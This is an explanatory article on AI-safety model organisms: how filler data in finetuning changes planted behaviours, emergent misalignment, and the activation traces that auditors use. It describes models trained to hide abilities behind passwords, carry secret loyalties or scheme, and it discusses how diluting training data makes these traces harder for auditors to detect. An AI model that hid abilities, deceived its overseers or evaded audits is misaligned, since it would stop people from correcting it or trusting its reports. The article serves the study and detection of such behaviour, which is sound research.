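# How filler data in the training of model organisms distorts alignment experiments

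## What is a model organism, and why is other data mixed into its training?

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers deliberately train to show a chosen behaviour, usually a bad or odd one, so that they can study it or test methods for finding and removing it. The term comes from biology, where researchers infect a mouse with a disease and look for treatments that might also work in people. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests its safety measures, explains this analogy in a December 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Many such treatments do not carry over to people, and Hubinger expects the same of models.

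The target behaviour is the behaviour that researchers plant (some papers call it a quirk), and the target data is the examples or documents that teach it. Many training sets also contain filler data, which is any other material, such as web pages, everyday chat, or conversations in which the model behaves properly. Researchers have good reasons to include filler, but a model learns from everything it trains on, and filler often makes up half of the training set. A comparison between an organism and the original model then picks up the effects of both the target data and the filler.

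### What model organisms are for

Researchers had almost no direct evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals once it is in use. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) therefore proposed building models with such failures on purpose and experimenting on them.

Researchers often use model organisms to test methods of detecting hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. An automated investigator questions a model, in some runs with tools that read its internals, and then makes ten guesses at what is wrong with it. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, they can mark the guesses right or wrong, which nobody can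 do for a commercial model whose hidden faults are unknown. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool.

Researchers also use model organisms to test remedies. They train a behaviour into a model, apply the safety training they would give a real product, and check whether the behaviour remains. Hubinger's team did this in *Sleeper Agents*, and the largest models kept the behaviour.

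A third line of work examines how a behaviour generalises beyond the examples that taught it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful data from one narrow field can make a model misbehave broadly. They finetuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and asked them eight open-ended questions. Up to 40% of the responses were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The best earlier open model, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones about a third of the time, so it was hard to tell whether it had a harmful disposition or was simply broken.

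How far results from model organisms apply to real systems depends on how the models acquired the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe a range of realism, from models that can do the undesirable thing once somebody trains or prompts them to, up to models that do it even though their developers designed the training to prevent it. The *AuditBench* models belong near the less realistic end. This is not a serious flaw in a test of detection methods if the planted behaviour is about as hard to detect as one that arose by itself, and the choice of filler directly affects whether it is.

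### How researchers build one

Researchers make most model organisms by narrow finetuning, which means training a finished chat model further on examples from one domain or of one behaviour. Critics doubt that this produces the same kind of model as the long and varied training of a commercial system.

The most direct method is supervised finetuning (SFT) on transcripts of conversations in which the assistant shows the target behaviour. Each training step adjusts the model so that it gives the assistant's words a higher probability. Sheshadri and colleagues generated their transcripts by instructing a "helpful-only" version of Anthropic's Claude to play an assistant with the target behaviour. A second Claude model invented scenarios and held two-turn conversations with it. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on these transcripts.

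Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on descriptions instead of demonstrations. The model reads generated documents, such as articles and reports, that state or presuppose a claim, and it comes to act as if the claim were true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim holds, such as one where cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model lists the types of document such a world would contain, proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises them after a round of criticism. The organism then learns to predict the text of these documents word by word, as it did earlier with web pages. Sheshadri and colleagues used this method to plant a behaviour. They generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which an AI called PRISM-4 had shown the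 behaviour, and told the finished organism that it was PRISM-4. They found organisms of this type easier to audit than those trained on transcripts, an early sign that the training method matters as well as the behaviour.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, training lowers the loss

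$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss ties the one to the other. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used this method to build a model that brings up submarines whenever the talk turns to military matters. They took existing responses about military subjects, had a language model work submarines into them, and kept the originals as the rejected halves of the pairs. Tone, length and most of the content are then much the same on both sides, so the pair mainly teaches the submarines. A transcript in SFT has no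 such partner, and the model learns its style along with its message.

Each of these methods can change all of a model's weights (full finetuning) or only a small addition to them. The usual addition is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $W + BA$. The inner dimension they share is called the rank. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a rank-64 adapter trains about one million numbers, while full finetuning trains 67 million. Sheshadri and colleagues used rank-64 adapters, while Szablewski and colleagues trained all the weights. Training only an adapter might have odd effects of its own, but it does not explain emergent misalignment, which Turner and colleagues also found with full finetuning. Their full finetune of a 14-billion-parameter model reached 36% misaligned responses, and a single rank-1 adapter produced between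 9.5% and 21.5%, depending on the dataset.

### Four kinds of filler data

Researchers mostly use ordinary web text as filler when they train a model on synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues mix 40,000 pages from C4, a public collection of web text, with 40,000 synthetic documents, because without measures like this the model mentions the planted fact where it does not belong. One of their organisms had learnt a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. Such a model may use Relyvrio as its main example when asked a general question about how the American drug regulator evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases.

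General chat and instruction data serve a similar purpose for transcripts. To keep their organisms normal on most inputs, Sheshadri and colleagues mixed 3,000 everyday conversations with 3,000 about the target behaviour. The opening messages came from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, but Claude wrote the replies, so even the ordinary half of the data trained Llama to imitate another model's style. Public datasets can cause other problems. Szablewski and colleagues took chat filler from HelpSteer3, a collection of rated responses, and discovered after their experiments that about 36% of it was duplicates.

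Benign counterexamples teach the model when *not* to show the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models with planted biases, such as choosing a low dosage for Asian patients. For each bias, they generated 1,500 case descriptions with the triggering feature and 500 without it. The 500 taught the model to give the original answer when the feature was absent. Without them, it might learn to choose low dosages for everybody. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the share of biased answers with and without the trigger, and they want the first to be high and the second low.

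Data labelled as target data can also include counterexamples. The scenarios behind the 3,000 *AuditBench* demonstrations include borderline situations where the behaviour should not appear. The nominal ratio of target data to other data is 1:1, but probably fewer than half of the 6,000 transcripts show the behaviour.

The last kind of filler preserves capabilities. A network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and one remedy is to replay part of the old material. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that trained on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of target data and another 300 million repeated from its pretraining data. Lost abilities can spoil an experiment. Wang and colleagues give the example of an organism that had trained only on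 answering "yes" or "no" to whether a customer should buy a car. When an investigator asked for the reasons behind a decision, it gave none.

These categories overlap, since a batch of web text can both dilute the synthetic documents and protect what the model knew before. Researchers also disagree on how much filler to use. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without undermining the target behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against chat filler unless it is specifically needed, because in their organisms it changed the style of the model's reasoning.

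### What changes when filler goes in

A confound is a factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the result by itself. If the patients who take a new drug are all younger than those who do not, age is a confound because it could explain a difference in recovery. Filler introduces confounds even when its content is harmless, and which ones it introduces depends on how researchers add it to the training set.

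A hypothetical model organism trains on 1,000 target samples in batches of ten, for 100 steps. To test how filler affects it, a researcher chooses a mixing ratio of 1:2, meaning two filler samples for each target sample. The researcher can either add filler to the target data or replace some of the target data with filler.

| Training set | Target samples | Filler samples | Target share | Training steps |
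|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Filler added | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 300 |
| Filler replaces target data | 333 | 667 | 33% | 100 |

Both mixtures have the same ratio, and a paper could describe either as "1:2 mixing". If the organism with added filler shows the target behaviour less often, the cause may be the content of the filler, the drop from ten target samples per step to about three, or the weight updates from the 200 extra steps. Replacement holds the number of steps constant but removes two thirds of the examples that teach the behaviour, and an organism trained on only 333 examples might well show a weaker behaviour even without filler.

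Real experiments have the same difficulty. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 web pages, so their most diluted organism trained on three times as much data as the undiluted one. In a separate test, using fewer synthetic documents also weakened the traces that training had left inside the model, along with the model's belief in the planted facts. If they had replaced documents with web pages, they could not have separated the effect of adding web pages from the effect of using fewer documents.

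Szablewski and colleagues instead adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate (the size of each update) until organisms with and without filler showed the behaviour about equally often. They regard the strength of the behaviour as a central confounder, because a model that shows its quirk more often may be easier to diagnose for that reason alone. But matching the behaviour made the organisms differ in nearly everything else. In one pair of DPO organisms with a preference for Italian food, the version with filler trained on 256 samples, half of them target data, and the version without filler trained on 2,560, at a tenth of the learning rate. The two showed the preference in 12.9% and 14.5% of responses, respectively. In a pair with false beliefs about cakes, the mixed organism instead saw more target data, about two and a half times as many samples as the unmixed one. Any difference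 between the members of such a pair therefore reflects the whole training setup, not just the filler.

Filler can change an organism's behaviour, its internal representations and how well the planted behaviour survives further training. The basic measure of behaviour is the behaviour rate, the share of responses to relevant prompts that show the target behaviour. Researchers also count how often the behaviour appears on unrelated prompts, to check whether it has spread beyond its intended context. To examine internal representations, they run the organism and the original model on the same text and record each model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Subtracting the original's activations from the organism's gives the activation difference, which can reveal a change even when the output looks normal. To test whether the behaviour survives, they train the organism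 further, either on data that should remove the behaviour or on unrelated data, then measure the behaviour rate again.

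## How can data that never mentions the behaviour change it?

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a penalty that grows when the model gives low probability to the text in its training set. A web page about gardening teaches an organism nothing about cakes or submarines, but the weight changes that teach the target behaviour may also make the model worse at predicting such pages. If the training set contains no such pages, this side effect does not raise the loss, so training does nothing to prevent it.

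### What narrow training leaves open

In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum argue that experiments with narrow finetuning may not carry over to deployed models. Companies train deployed models on much of the internet and then on a diverse mixture of tasks. The data in a narrow finetune covers only a small part of the model's behaviour, and the loss doesn't measure the rest. Cloud and Slocum call this underspecification. They say it can lead to strange or degenerate behaviour, such as emergent misalignment, that a broader loss would have prevented.

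They also worry about salience, meaning that training data about a single subject may bias the model's representations towards that subject everywhere. Slocum saw this while planting false facts to build test cases for auditors. The facts came up where they did not belong, as in the Relyvrio example, and colleagues who decoded the intermediate activations into words found the facts there before anybody had asked a relevant question, which made the auditors' job too easy. Slocum and Cloud later trained on a mixture of synthetic documents and generic text. The new models still treated the facts as true, but the facts seemed less salient. This was an informal observation, and Slocum and others later followed it up by measuring activation differences.

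Narrowly trained behaviour may also be fragile, meaning that it breaks more easily when the context changes. Some evidence comes from work on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A researcher who co-wrote a paper on these models reported that, in a small toy task, locks that came from finetuning were more fragile than locks trained in from scratch. The researcher guessed that the paper had therefore underestimated the number of examples needed to unlock a model by a factor of two to ten.

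Cloud and Slocum's list ends with the order of the data, the state of the optimiser and the use of low-rank adapters. Filler does little about these, since an organism trained with filler still learns its behaviour at the very end of training, often through an adapter. Making a behaviour less salient also doesn't always make it more realistic. Cloud and Slocum point out that if a model really schemed against its developers, scheming might be salient in unrelated contexts too. One reader objected that all training after pretraining is narrow in this sense, and that commercial models show the same faults. Another answered that researchers' finetuning is narrower still, which seems right.

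### Filler as replay

Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, replay old data to prevent forgetting, a technique also called rehearsal. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces the technique to a 1995 paper by Robins. It is now the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026).

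If $p$ is the share of target data, the loss on a mixture is

$$L_{\text{mix}} = p\,L_{\text{target}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{filler}}$$

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the second term works as a regulariser, because it penalises changes that make the model worse at what it could already do. Very little old data may be enough. In their experiments, across 12 subject areas and models of up to 1.27 billion parameters, forgetting was largely prevented when pretraining data made up 1% of the mixture. By their fitted formula, when the new data is scientific papers, the part of the forgetting that grows with the amount of new data falls to about a quarter of what it would be without that 1%.

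This works best when the filler resembles what the model would have written anyway. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, compared ordinary training on replayed text with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\log \pi_0-\log \pi\right]$$

which measures how far the predictions of the model in training, $\pi$, have moved from those of the original, $\pi_0$. It is zero if they have not moved at all. When the original model generates the replayed text itself, the two methods push the weights in the same direction on average. With text from elsewhere they come apart. Marek and colleagues taught a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's own pretraining data is not public, so they substituted the data behind another model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty on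 this text almost eliminated forgetting, but ordinary training on it caused *more* forgetting than using no replay at all. They suggest that the model had to learn the new text's distribution as well as Verilog.

Most filler in model organisms is text that the model being trained didn't write, such as C4 pages or conversations with replies written by Claude, and researchers train on it with the ordinary loss. The filler may therefore partly preserve the original model and partly act as another finetune on top of the intended one.

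Filler can even help a model learn the target data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on a small stock of maths, code or instructions. Mixing in the best amount of generic web text improved performance on the target material as much as increasing that material by a factor of 1.09 to 1.87 without it. An organism trained on a mixture might therefore learn its planted behaviour better than one trained on the same examples without filler.

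### A toy model of the trade-off

The following model is an illustration, not a description of a real network. Suppose that finetuning can do only one thing, which is to add a constant shift of size $b$ to the model's activations, whatever text it is reading. The target data is best served by $b=1$, and every departure from that costs $(b-1)^2$. The original model already predicts the filler well, so on filler the best shift is zero and any other costs $k b^2$. The number $k$ expresses how much the shift damages predictions on that particular filler. The average cost is

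$$p(b-1)^2+(1-p)\,k\,b^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

$$b=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)k}$$

With $r$ filler samples for every target sample, this simplifies to $b = 1/(1+rk)$.

| Target data to filler | $k=0.1$ | $k=1$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1:0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1:1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1:2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

At a ratio of 1:0.1, with one filler sample for every ten target samples, the shift barely shrinks if $k$ is 1 but halves if $k$ is 10. The reduction depends only on the product $rk$. If the shift damages one kind of filler ten times as much as another, a tenth as many samples of it will reduce the shift equally. A paper that reports only the mixing ratio $r$ therefore omits $k$, the other factor that determines the result.

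Finetuning can amount to adding a roughly constant shift to a model's activations, even on unrelated text. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) finetuned Gemma 3 12B with adapters on single layers and recorded the vector that each adapter added to the activations. Nearly all the vectors lay along the same line, both on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For several tasks, adding one fixed vector worked as well as the adapter.

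*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also gives direct evidence of the trade-off. Minder and colleagues took three organisms trained on synthetic documents and undid the average shift by restoring the original model's activations along that one direction. This raised the loss on the synthetic documents in all three models. It lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two of them, so the shift had been making those two worse at predicting such text. In the third, a small Gemma model, finetuning had changed the representations so much that restoring almost any direction was disruptive.

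The formula can't account for Kotha and Liang's finding, because in it filler can only weaken the shift. It is also smooth, and real learning may not be. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall the details. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the data, but about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Longer training hardly helped. With biographies at 20% of the data, a smaller model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity, which a small model uses for whatever lowers its total loss most. A large model learning a single quirk is unlikely to be that short of capacity, but it would still be unwise to assume that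 halving the target share halves the behaviour.

### If the model can tell target data from filler

So far, the toy model has had to use the same shift on all data, but a real language model can easily distinguish a medical question from a recipe. If it can use $b=1$ on target data and $b=0$ on filler, its loss falls to zero, and the behaviour stays at full strength wherever the text looks like target data.

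Whether training finds this solution depends on how much it reduces the loss. With target data alone, a constant shift of 1 already gives zero loss, so distinguishing contexts cannot improve on it. For $k=1$, the best constant shift gives a loss of 0.08 at a ratio of 1:0.1 and 0.25 at 1:1. Suppose that learning to tell the texts apart adds a penalty of, say, 0.1. The organism with little filler would then keep a constant shift, and the one with more filler would switch to behaviour tied to context. A test on prompts unlike the target data might miss this difference in kind and show only that the behaviour had become rarer. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) found that models trained on mixtures can look aligned on ordinary questions and misbehave on prompts that resemble the harmful data.

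*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a related toy model, for reinforcement learning. It treats a language model as a weighted mixture of ready-made policies,

$$\pi_w(y|x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y|x)$$

where training changes the weights $w_i$ but leaves the policies alone. Imagine that one policy gives bad advice on everything and another gives it only on medicine. If both fit bad medical advice equally well, training on that advice cannot separate them, and the organism will follow whichever had more weight to begin with. Good advice on other subjects counts against only the policy that is bad at everything. By this reasoning, a modest amount of filler ought to produce a narrowly misaligned model.

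### Why general misalignment is easier to learn

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal. An earlier forum post on the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that a model finetuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave such advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, but also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

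They then mixed in good advice from other domains. The model still became emergently misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Misaligned answers to general questions fell to zero only when they diluted the bad advice 1:12, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The two behaviours weakened together, as they would under a single constant shift.

So they tried a KL penalty. They had GPT-4o write a parallel version of each medical example in another domain, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. During training they minimised both the usual loss on the bad medical advice and the KL divergence from the original model on the parallel examples. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This probably worked better than mixing partly because the penalty also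 covered incorrect answers. Training on good financial advice gives the model no examples of bad financial advice, whereas the penalty directly raises the loss when the model makes such advice more probable. Researchers can also adjust the penalty's strength without adding data. When the penalty was too weak, the models could show no misalignment at first, but it came back when the researchers scaled up the finetuned weights.

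Soligo and colleagues then asked why training tends to produce the general solution rather than the narrow one. They compared general and narrow versions of steering vectors (fixed vectors added to the activations), rank-1 adapters and rank-32 adapters, each trained on one layer of a 48-layer model. The general solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss on the *medical* training data with a smaller change to the model. It was also more stable, as adding random noise to the trained weights raised its loss more slowly. When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it reverted to general misalignment. In slides for a talk on the work, they acknowledge that these measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they had not tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise.

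Surprisingly, a model that is bad at everything fits bad medical advice better than one trained to be bad only at medicine. In the comments on the post, Turner suggested that the narrow model relies on an imperfect "if medical" filter. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the training answer, so a few very low probabilities can raise the average loss a lot. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, while a narrow model gives it 0.8 nine times out of ten but 0.001 when the filter fails. The narrow model has a higher average probability, but its loss is 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the general model.

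Other readers doubted this, because models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat a question as medical when unsure. One reader proposed a milder version in which the filter never fails outright. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, so a narrow model has to hedge slightly, which puts it at a disadvantage to the general model, which never has to hedge. This seems more plausible, and one could test it by checking whether narrow models are less confident in their bad advice on borderline questions.

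Another objection is that the comparison was unequal. Soligo and colleagues trained the narrow model under an extra penalty, which usually worsens the loss on everything else. This weakens the evidence from the loss, but it does not obviously explain why the narrow solution is also more sensitive to noise. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for alternatives by varying the learning schedule instead of relying on such a penalty. They found no strong run that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This result fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, though a failed search cannot show that no such alternative exists.

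Mixing in benign data can reduce emergent misalignment, so the conclusion in Soligo's slides about the mixing experiments, "Data mixing doesn't work", is too strong as a general rule. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) added benign examples equal to only 5% of the harmful data. They excluded refusals and chose examples that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, which in the toy model means filler with a high $k$. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.8% to 1.5%, while bad answers to medical questions stayed at about 52%. Randomly chosen examples reduced the general rate only to 4.4%. A KL penalty computed on the harmful training data also reduced misaligned answers to general questions, but it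 cut bad medical answers to 36%.

The two teams used different models, harmful datasets and filler, so it is unclear which difference explains their disagreement. Soligo and colleagues mixed in good advice from other specialist domains, whereas Kaczér and colleagues used general instructions, which are probably closer to the open-ended questions in the test. If so, their filler may have taught the model to behave well specifically on that type of question, and we could not infer from the low rate how it answers a general question that looks like a medical one.

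## Does filler remove the traces that narrow training leaves inside a model?

Mixing web text into the training set removes most of the traces that current tools can find. The main evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025, published at ICLR 2026). Minder and colleagues showed that narrow finetuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that this shift reveals what the model was trained on. They then diluted the training data with web pages and measured how much of the trace remained. In some organisms the planted belief weakened too, which makes the result harder to interpret.

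### How to read a trace

Minder and colleagues run the original model and the organism on 10,000 web texts and record the middle-layer activation, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, for each of the first five tokens. For each token position $j$ they average the difference over all $N$ texts:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_i)-h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

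Here $h^{\text{ft}}$ is the finetuned model's activation and $h^{\text{base}}$ is the original model's. Finetuning may change how the model processes a gardening page differently from how it changes the processing of a football report. Averaging cancels most of these text-specific changes and leaves whatever is common to all the texts. Because the model processes text from left to right, it has almost no context at the first few tokens, so a shift towards cakes there is very unlikely to be a response to the text. The most revealing position varied between organisms, but later positions, up to the 128th, generally revealed less.

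The average difference is still only a list of numbers. One way to translate it into words is the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to it directly, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\right)$$

The matrix $W_U$ normally converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies $W_U$ to the difference instead, so if the difference points towards "cake", that token should rank near the top. However, the logit lens can miss information in the middle layers, because they may represent a concept differently from the last layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that a layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to match $W_U$.

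Patchscope gets round this by using the model's own later layers to translate the average difference into words. The finetuned model receives a prompt in which each word maps to itself ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello"), followed by a question mark. At the question mark, the researcher replaces the middle-layer activation with the average difference. The later layers then process the difference as if it stood for a word, and the pattern in the prompt leads the model to output that word. Because the example words influenced the results, Minder and colleagues used three prompts with different words and kept only the tokens that ranked highly with all three. They also tried 30 strengths for the inserted vector and had a language model choose the one that gave the most coherent set of tokens. Patchscope gave clearer results than the logit lens.

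They also used the average difference as a steering vector. While the organism wrote, they added a multiple of the difference at every token, and they searched for the largest multiple at which at least eight of ten sample replies stayed coherent. Given one test prompt for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered organism trained on risky financial advice began with "Triple the risk to make returns?" and went on to recommend high-growth stocks.

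All three methods discard the length of the average difference. Patchscope and steering first rescale it to the length of a typical activation, and the normalisation step in the logit lens has the same effect. The results therefore show the direction of the shift but not its size, which limits what we can conclude about the effect of filler.

### How much the traces reveal

Minder and colleagues studied 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learnt false facts from synthetic documents, and six were trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Another six had learnt to give hints about a secret word in a guessing game. The last was trained on sequences of numbers that make a model prefer cats.

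A language model judged which of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the training objective. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% were relevant, depending on the organism type and the model. The cat organism was trained only on numbers, yet its list included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", so the traces can reflect what a model has learnt as well as the words it trained on. The exact percentages depend on the judge, as three judges agreed only moderately about which tokens were relevant, but all three found many more relevant tokens in the activation differences than in the activations of either model alone.

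To test whether these clues help an auditor, Minder and colleagues built an agent on GPT-5. They gave it the token lists and, for each of 20 prompts, one steered and one ordinary reply. It could then send further prompts to both the organism and the original model before describing the purpose of the finetuning. A comparison agent received only the ordinary replies but could send more prompts than the first agent. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

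| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Specific details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A broad answer is enough for a grade of 2. In the grading guide's example, "business strategy" earns a 2 for a model trained on documents about why productivity at Mercedes rose. To earn a 4 on a false-fact organism, the agent must describe about a quarter of the planted facts in general terms or state a tenth of them exactly. The traces therefore reveal the subject of the training much more reliably than its content. How much the traces help compared with chatting alone also depends on the type of organism. The chat-only agents did very well on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly revealed that they were playing a game.

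Training all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter made the traces slightly stronger, so they are not a by-product of such adapters. The traces also show up in a model's output. *Diff Mining* describes a method that compares the scores two models give to possible next tokens in unrelated text, and the differences reveal the subject of the finetuning.

Minder and colleagues checked whether ordinary finetuning leaves similar traces by comparing the pretrained and chat versions of three commercial open models. They found no clear sign of them, except at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, where seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" counted as relevant. They also compared five false-fact organisms on each of two base models with the pretrained versions, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the narrow finetuning. The agent still identified the false facts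 about as well as before. Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces in narrow organisms are artificially strong.

The first of these tests is weaker evidence than it looks. It used a public chat dataset because the real chat-training data was not available. Chat training also has no subject that a token could name. It might shift every activation towards politeness or bullet points, and a judge looking for relevant words could easily miss that.

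Three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images make a better comparison, because each has a definite subject but a more varied training set. The traces were almost absent from these models, which suggests that traces fade as the training data becomes more varied, though the models also differed from the other organisms in several other ways. An agent that had only the activation differences still did better than an agent that could only chat with the models, using 50 prompts.

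### Why training produces the shift

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting to training data that is all about one subject, and their evidence comes from undoing the shift. While the organism processed a text, they replaced the part of its activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model:

$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

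The matrix $P$ extracts the component along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps everything else. If the loss rises after the replacement, the shift was helping the model predict that text, and if it falls, the shift was making its predictions worse.

For all three base models (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B), the replacement raised the loss on the synthetic documents. It lowered the loss on web text for Qwen and Llama, as the overfitting explanation predicts, but not for Gemma. Replacing the activation along random directions barely changed the loss, so the effect did not come merely from interfering with the network.

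In Gemma, the loss on web text rose too, though by less than on the synthetic documents. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model had come to rely on the direction they replaced. They did not test this, but it is plausible, because the replacement feeds one network's activations into another network's later layers. If Gemma's later layers had learnt to subtract the cake shift whenever the text was not about cakes, then after the shift was removed they would subtract something that was no longer there, and the predictions would get worse. The Gemma result therefore neither supports nor refutes the overfitting explanation.

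They also tried to block the shift during training. They measured an organism's average differences, then repeated the finetuning while removing those directions from the middle layer at every step. This weakened the traces only modestly, and the agent's performance fell in only one of three models. The models presumably learned to use other directions with much the same effect. If the training data rewards a constant shift, removing specific directions is unlikely to be enough, which is a good reason to change the data instead.

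### What happens when web text goes in

For the mixing experiment, Minder and colleagues kept the set of 40,000 synthetic documents fixed and varied the number of C4 pages added to it, from 4,000 (a ratio of 1:0.1) to 80,000 (1:2). They used the same three base models and three sets of false facts, which were about cake baking, the approval of Relyvrio, and a 2022 referendum in which Kansas voters supposedly removed protections for abortion rights.

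They also measured how firmly each organism believed the false facts by averaging three tests. The first is a multiple-choice question with a true and a false answer. In the second, a judge reads the organism's answers to open questions and decides whether they better match the true or the false version. In the third, the organism reads descriptions of both versions and works out which is more likely.

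Even the 4,000 pages markedly weakened the traces. In Qwen and Gemma, the traces kept weakening as the share of web text grew, though some relevant tokens remained in Qwen at every ratio. At 1:2, steering barely increased the replies' similarity to the synthetic documents in any of the three models. The auditing agents already failed at 1:1, where none reached an average grade of 2, so they could no longer reliably identify even the general subject.

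Llama was the extreme case. Its traces fell to the baseline at a ratio of 1:0.1, but its belief in the false facts also declined, considerably more than Qwen's and Gemma's did.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* states in its conference abstract that mixing "is enough to remove this bias". A fuller version states that mixing is enough to "mostly remove" it and that the researchers cannot rule out further problems. The second wording fits their results better. When they repeated the replacement test on the 1:2 organisms, undoing the average shift still raised the loss on the synthetic documents by roughly half as much as in the undiluted organisms. The increase was smaller even though the diluted organisms had trained for three times as many steps and so had moved further from the original model, which should make any replacement more disruptive.

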